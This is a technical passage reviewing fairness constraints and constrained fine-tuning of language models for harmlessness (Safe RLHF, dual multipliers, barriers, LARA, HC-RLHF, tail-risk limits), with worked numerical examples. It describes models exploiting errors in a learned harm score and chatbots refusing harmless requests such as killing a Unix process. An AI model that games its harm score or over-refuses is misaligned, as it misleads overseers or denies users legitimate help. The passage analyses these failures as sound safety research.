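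A method that minimises the loss of the worst-served group also left both groups worse off on five datasets, so choosing a better objective is not enough. Ordinary data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, was the most reliable method. It left both groups at least as well off on all seven datasets, although the accuracy gap between them grew on five.

The no-harm criterion can itself be written as a set of constraints that keep each group's risk no higher than under ordinary training. In the bank example, these constraints would conflict with the 10-point limit. The unconstrained rule is already the most accurate one for each group, so any change that reduces the difference lowers some group's accuracy. An image classifier that generalises poorly can still become more accurate for every group, which helps to explain why augmentation works.

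Levelling down still occurs when each group has its own cut-off. Tomar applied group cut-offs for equalised odds to four Census tasks, and accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. When error rates must be exactly equal, no group can do better than the group with the least informative scores allows, so the other groups' results get worse. The average of the true positive and true negative rates fell less, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-served combination. Most of these models would fail an ordinary review, since only 1.7% of those that reduced a difference between groups stayed within one point of the unconstrained accuracy. Allowing a small difference in error rates, as Cruz and Hardt do, lets each group stay closer to its own best result.

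### When constrained training is still needed

Suppose the bank sees only whether an applicant is stronger or weaker, not which group they belong to. It then cannot use group cut-offs and has to treat all weaker applicants alike. The most accurate way to reduce the difference to 10 points is to accept all the stronger applicants and a random two-thirds of the weaker ones. The bank then accepts 87% of A and 77% of B, and its accuracy falls to 59.8%, compared with 70.5% when it knows the group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) calls this extra loss "the cost of group-blindness" in its subtitle.

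Other features can reduce the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint if they help to distinguish the groups. Constrained training lets a network learn to use these features to shift its decisions. Training requires group labels, but the network can then assess people without them. The network may rely on stand-ins for group membership, such as a postcode, which can raise the same legal questions as using the group directly.

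As an alternative to constrained training, Menon and Williamson suggest training one ordinary model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining them with the formula for individual cut-offs, so changing the fairness level requires no retraining. On German credit records, with age over 25 as the group, this was generally competitive with an existing method that imposed the constraint during training. But both models have to estimate probabilities well, which is harder with images than with a small table.

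Constrained training also helps when a model is too simple to serve every group well. Suppose a model can use only one of two features, and group A makes up 90% of the population. The first feature gives the right answer for 95% of A and 50% of B. The second gives the right answer for 85% of each group. Unconstrained training selects the first because its overall accuracy is 90.5%, compared with 85% for the second.

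If the groups' accuracies may differ by at most 5 points, this model can comply only by lowering A's accuracy to 55%, because its scores contain no information about B and no cut-off can raise B's accuracy. Overall accuracy then drops to 54.5%. Constrained training would instead choose the second feature, which gives 85% accuracy in both groups, 10 points lower than the original model for A and 35 points higher for B. A larger network could use both features and might not need the constraint.

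Finally, many requirements, such as robustness to attacks, do not concern differences between groups. The unconstrained FMNIST network misclassified every attacked image, and using a different cut-off for each group of people would not change that. The network has to learn different features, so the requirement has to influence training.

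## Limiting harmful output when fine-tuning language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, some of it harmful. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples and human judgements. In constrained fine-tuning, they try to make the answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm within a limit.

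Given a prompt x, the model π gives the answer y with probability π(y | x). Two other trained networks score each answer, one for helpfulness, r(x, y), and one for harm, c(x, y). The problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where the averages run over prompts and over the model's answers to them. The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term penalises moving away from the reference model, and β sets the price. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, explain why training should not maximise the reward alone. The learned reward is an inaccurate stand-in for what people want, and pushing it too high often makes the answers worse.

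### Reweighting the reference model

This problem is concave in the answer probabilities, because expected reward and expected harm are linear in them and the KL divergence is convex. It is not concave in the network's parameters. If some distribution of answers has expected harm below τ, there is no duality gap.

The harm score c(x, y) can be a yes-or-no verdict. A language model is already randomised because it samples its answers, and the expected harm of a half-and-half mixture of two models is exactly halfway between theirs. Training doesn't need a smooth surrogate for the verdict, because the gradient of the expected harm E[c] is the average of c(x, y) times the gradient of ln π(y | x), which uses only the value of the harm score.

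Because we now maximise, the Lagrangian subtracts λ(E[c] − τ), and the dual problem minimises over λ. For a fixed λ, consider the distribution

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives

L(π, λ) = E[β ln Z_λ(x)] + λτ − β KL(π‖π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. The best model for a given multiplier is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β). The remaining terms are the dual function, whose slope is τ minus the expected harm under π_λ.

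Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference model. A has reward 1 and harm 1, and B has 0 for both. Without a limit on expected harm, A's probability rises from 0.5 to e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Expected harm equals A's probability, so a limit of 0.3 requires e^(1−λ) = 0.3/0.7, which gives λ = 1.85. The objective, reward minus the KL term, falls from 0.62 to 0.22. Tightening the limit to 0.29 would lower it by about 0.019, which is close to the multiplier λ times 0.01.

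A fixed penalty with a weight of 1.85 would give the same model. How precisely the developer has to choose that weight depends on β:

| Weight on harm | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 1.85 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |

With β = 0.1, the right weight is 1.08, and small errors in it change the model's behaviour greatly. As β approaches zero, the model switches abruptly from A to B at a weight of 1, and this kind of abrupt switch makes training oscillate. The KL term makes the switch gradual. It also prevents reweighting from reducing any probability to zero, so no finite multiplier can enforce a limit of zero harm in this example.

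### Separate judgements of help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then fine-tunes the language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers handled harm in work published between 2022 and 2024. Some trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harm, and others combined the scores of separate models. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Anthropic researchers who in 2022 trained one reward model on three parts helpfulness data to one part harmlessness data. That ratio works like a fixed penalty weight, in that nobody can tell beforehand how much harm it will permit.

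*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ratio with a limit. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

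The reward model learns from the rankings using the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid. The harm model uses the same formula, with harm scores in place of rewards, for the probability that y₁ is more harmful than y₂. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they aren't enough to enforce a limit on harm. Adding 5 to the harm score of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison, but it can push scores above a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues therefore add a term to the harm model's loss that pushes the scores of answers labelled harmful above zero and those of answers labelled safe below it.

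The initial requirement is that no answer may have a harm score c above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so the constraint limits the average instead, requiring E[c] + d ≤ 0, where the developer chooses the margin d. Primal-dual training then updates the language model on the combined score r − λc, where r is the reward and λ is the weight on harm.

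Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Both the new data and the constraint contributed to that improvement, so a comparison with training on a fixed weighting of the two scores is more informative. Dai and colleagues report that their method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better in that comparison too. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

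### Finding the multiplier

Several later groups reused the same starting model, a set of about 30,000 comparisons, and the reward and harm models from Safe RLHF. This makes their results easier to compare, but any error in that harm model affects all of them.

Huang and colleagues find the multiplier before training starts. The dual function is convex, has only one variable per constraint, and depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores, so a developer can sample those answers once and minimise the function directly. Huang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The developer can reuse the same scores for other limits or other values of β, and then needs only one ordinary fine-tuning run, on r − λc. The constraint requires the model to improve on the reference model's safety score by a margin b, so any constant that the scoring model adds to the scores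 of all answers to a prompt cancels out.

The multiplier λ found this way is right for π_λ, which the trained network only approximates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore correct λ during training. They start from the one-shot multiplier. After each pass through the data, they sample 64 answers to each of 600 prompts from the current model, measure the safety score, and update λ. They use the same total number of passes as the one-shot method.

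When the required improvement in the safety score ranged from 3 to 9 points, the iterative method stayed close to each requirement, while the one-shot method fell short of the low ones and overshot the high ones. At the same level of safety, the iterative method also produced more helpful models.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness under separate constraints on harmlessness and humour. The table shows six of their fourteen combinations.

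| Required gain in harmlessness | Required gain in humour | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

A stricter harmlessness requirement reduced the gain in helpfulness far more than a stricter humour requirement did. Raising the humour requirement from 0.30 to 1.20 lowered the gain by 0.15. Raising the harmlessness requirement from 0.50 to 0.95, with humour almost unchanged, lowered it by 0.51.

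Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the trained model and the ideal one, using the parametrisation gap ν between answer distributions and what the network can represent. The constraint values differ by at most

2√(L̂(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν),

where M is the largest reward or constraint value in size, ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers, and L̂ depends on the curvature of the dual function. If that curvature is at most L everywhere and equals μ at the optimum, L̂ = L + L²/μ. The bound on the main objective is ‖λ‖₁ times the constraint bound, plus a term proportional to ν.

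In the two-answer example, the curvature is the variance of the harm score divided by β, so L = 0.25 and μ = 0.21. With ν = 0.01, the constraint bound is 0.29, almost as large as the limit of 0.3. The corresponding bound for the one-shot method is only 0.14, but that method did worse in the experiments, so a developer can't use bounds this loose to choose between the methods.

As with classes that allow splicing, the definition of ν is stricter than necessary for the argument. Here, networks only have to come close to a few reweighted versions of the reference model, which is plausible when the model stays near its starting point.

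### Steadier updates and barriers

Safe RLHF updates the language model and the multiplier together, which can produce the oscillation described earlier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses optimistic updates instead. Its implementation applies the PI rule from earlier, with κ equal to the step size, to the logarithm of the multiplier.

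If the updates are exact and act directly on answer probabilities, the distance to the solution provably shrinks by a constant factor per step. For a network, some error remains, and it depends partly on the smallest probability the reference model gives to any answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more than 10^450 possible answers of 100 pieces, so some have probabilities below 10^(−450). The result explains why the method should be stable, but it gives little indication of how close a real language model will get to the solution.

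The small test problem is the two-answer example with β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives A a probability of 0.3. With step sizes of 0.6, plain updates never converged, but optimistic updates did. Plain updates would also have converged with a smaller step size for the multiplier. Near the solution, plain simultaneous updates converge if that step size is below β divided by the variance of the harm score, which is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24.

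Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with step sizes deliberately made large enough to destabilise plain updates. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. This is good evidence that it tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, but the experiment does not show whether it beats plain updates with well-chosen ones.

Dhillon and colleagues do without learned multipliers, which they found extremely sensitive to the learning rate. They add a logarithmic barrier to the loss, a term that grows as the model approaches a limit. For one constraint, the barrier's slope is

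μ/max(slack, μ²),

where slack is the distance below the limit (negative if the model exceeds it) and μ is a setting that training gradually reduces. The slope acts as a multiplier. It is small when there is plenty of slack and reaches its maximum of 1/μ when the slack is μ² or less.

In the two-answer example, μ = 1 gives a slope of 1, which leaves A's probability at 0.5, above the limit. The probability settles at about 0.25 with μ = 0.1 and about 0.295 with μ = 0.01. Starting with a very small μ would get closer to the limit at once, but the loss would be so steep near the limit that training would become unstable.

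Their method also merges two stages of fine-tuning by training the model to reproduce good example answers, subject to minimum average scores for properties such as harmlessness or length. The examples keep the model competent at its task, so training needs no reference model in memory. They report that barriers and learned multipliers both satisfied the constraints, but barriers gave a lower loss on the main task. They have no proof that the method converges for language models.

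### Applying the limit without retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and select among its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called LARA. It uses a small set of prompts to estimate the multiplier λ. Expected harm under π_λ falls as λ rises, so a binary search can find the value that just meets the limit. LARA then draws N answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called best-of-N sampling.

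LARA has a bound on the error in its estimated multiplier, but the bound grows exponentially with the size of the scores divided by β. If rewards and harm scores lie between −1 and 1, β = 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 2, reducing just one term of the bound to 0.1 would require about 670 billion sampled answers per prompt. The case for using LARA in practice therefore depends on its experiments.

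Best-of-N sampling also differs from the reweighting that the theory describes. In the two-answer example, r − λc is 1 − λ for A and 0 for B. With N = 4, the system returns A with a probability of 0.94 for any λ below 1, but only 0.06 for any λ above 1, because all four samples must then be A. The multiplier of 1.85 therefore gives 0.06 instead of the intended 0.30. The change is more gradual when answers have many different scores, and in tests on two models with three billion parameters, the calibrated multiplier met the limit without an unnecessary loss of helpfulness.

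On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-N sampling balanced helpfulness and harm best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did best overall. LARA may be the better choice for a developer who lacks the resources to fine-tune a model again whenever the limit changes, although it has to generate and score several answers for every reply.

These results came from learned reward and harm models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same answers hardly changed with the multiplier, even between no penalty and one far above the calibrated value. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it may have been rating general quality. Alternatively, a higher multiplier may have mostly changed the learned scores and had little effect on actual harm. Human ratings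 could distinguish between these explanations.

### What a satisfied limit shows

The constraint applies to the learned harm score, and training searches for answers that score well. The constraint therefore suppresses only the harmful answers that the harm model detects.

Add a third answer, A′, to the example. It is as helpful and as harmful as A, but the harm model wrongly gives it a score of 0. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.49, A′ 0.01 and B 0.5. Training with a limit of 0.3 produces:

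| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of A′ | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Probability of B | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Measured harm | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Actual harm | 0.34 | 0.998 |

Both models satisfy the constraint exactly. With β = 1, the KL term keeps the model near the reference model, and the error does little damage. With β = 0.1, the same error affects 70% of the trained model's answers, up from 1% of the reference model's, and almost all of the trained model's answers are harmful. A harm model that is accurate on the reference model's answers can therefore be badly wrong on the answers of the model it helped to train. One way to catch this is to label the new model's answers, as in each round of Safe RLHF.

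The evaluation has to be independent too. Zhang et al. and Li et al. mainly measured safety with the same harm model they used in training. Such a test shows whether the optimisation worked, but it can't reveal errors in the harm model's scores.

Another difficulty, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), is that the harm model of Dai and colleagues must give one answer a higher harm score even when both answers in a comparison are harmless. This would not matter if the limit applied to each answer separately, but under a limit on the average, a language model can offset harmful answers by making safe ones score even lower. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead fine-tunes a language model with supervised learning to score harm, and replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

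When a limit applies to average harm, safe answers can offset harmful ones. If harmful answers score +1 and safe answers score −1, a model that is harmful 1% of the time averages −0.98, which is below a limit of zero, but a model that is harmful half the time also meets the limit. If safe answers scored −9, the model could be harmful 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report safety scores near 20 for some answers and below −20 for others, so one very safe answer can cancel out one very unsafe one.

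The mix of prompts affects the average in the same way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers, scored +1, to every dangerous prompt and safe answers, scored −1, to all the rest. It satisfies a limit of zero as long as no more than half of the prompts are dangerous. Adding ordinary prompts to the training data therefore loosens the constraint, even though the limit stays at zero.

One remedy is to limit the share of answers that score above zero, which Dhillon and colleagues describe as a chance constraint. A very safe answer then counts the same as a barely safe one. But this constraint also treats a mildly rude answer and detailed instructions for a weapon as equally bad, and it still relies on the harm model to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

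A model can also meet any of these limits by refusing to answer. The reward discourages this if it measures helpfulness well, but some chatbots have refused to explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which is an ordinary way to stop a program. Tests of a constrained model should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Limits with high confidence

HC-RLHF, a high-confidence method by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, addresses sampling error. During training, it limits the average harm plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which leaves a margin. It then runs a Seldonian safety test on the finished model using separate prompts.

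They ran the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a failure probability of 10%. None of the runs returned a model that broke the limit, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a model with three billion parameters, at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, though there was only one run at each limit. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. A safety margin apparently doesn't have to make a model less helpful, at least for models this small.

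The guarantee applies only to the average learned harm score for prompts from the same distribution, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They also train their harm model on comparisons alone, without the additional term that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. A claim that average harm is below zero with 90% confidence therefore depends on a zero point that the training data did not determine.

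A safety test can also miss rare failures. The comparison between limits used 4,000 prompts set aside for testing safety. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 10,000, there is a 67% chance that a test of that size will contain no such answer. Neither the average nor the standard deviation would then reflect the failure.

### Limits on the worst answers

A tail-risk limit applies to the harm of the worst answers instead of the average harm across all answers. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst answers, such as the worst 1%. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers had harm +1 and the rest −1, the worst 1% average +1, so the model would violate a limit of zero. The worst 5% average −0.6, because four-fifths of them are safe, so the model would meet the same limit. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how rare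 the harms of concern are.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD, a method that compares the new model's whole distribution of harm scores with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given score, a condition called stochastic dominance. In practice, RAD sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest, pairs them by rank, adds up the amounts by which the new model's scores are lower, and requires the total to be at least κ. Weights can give more importance to the highest scores, and if all the weight is on those scores, RAD targets CVaR.

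The total counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose lower scores are better, and the reference model scores −1 on 99% of its answers and +1 on the other 1%. A new model scores −12 on 99% of its answers and +5 on the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.99 × 11, or about 10.9. This satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, even though the worst answers have become much worse. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this by adding the deteriorations back, and they report that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training. Giving the worst answers more weight also prevents the problem in this example.

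The fine-tuned model was a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The table gives the share of answers that the harm model rated safe, and the results of a comparison with Safe RLHF, judged by GPT-4o-mini, on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The training data did not include HarmBench prompts.

| Method | Rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
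|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| RAD, single high quantile | 88% | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |

With equal weights, RAD did about as well as Safe RLHF, so comparing whole distributions did not help by itself. The improvement came from putting more weight on the worst answers, but the CVaR version's lead on HarmBench was still smaller than the variation between its three training runs. The exponential version had a clearer lead and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

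The CVaR version, which limits harm in the tail, had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, but its worst answers had lower harm scores. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a medical assistant, where one dangerous answer can matter more than a slight decline in many others. A general chatbot might do better with weights that rise more gradually.

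Tail limits need much more data than limits on the average, because only the worst answers provide information about the tail. In a batch of 128 answers, the worst 1% is about one answer. To show in testing, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is severely harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 randomly sampled answers with no severe cases, and a judge that can reliably recognise such cases.
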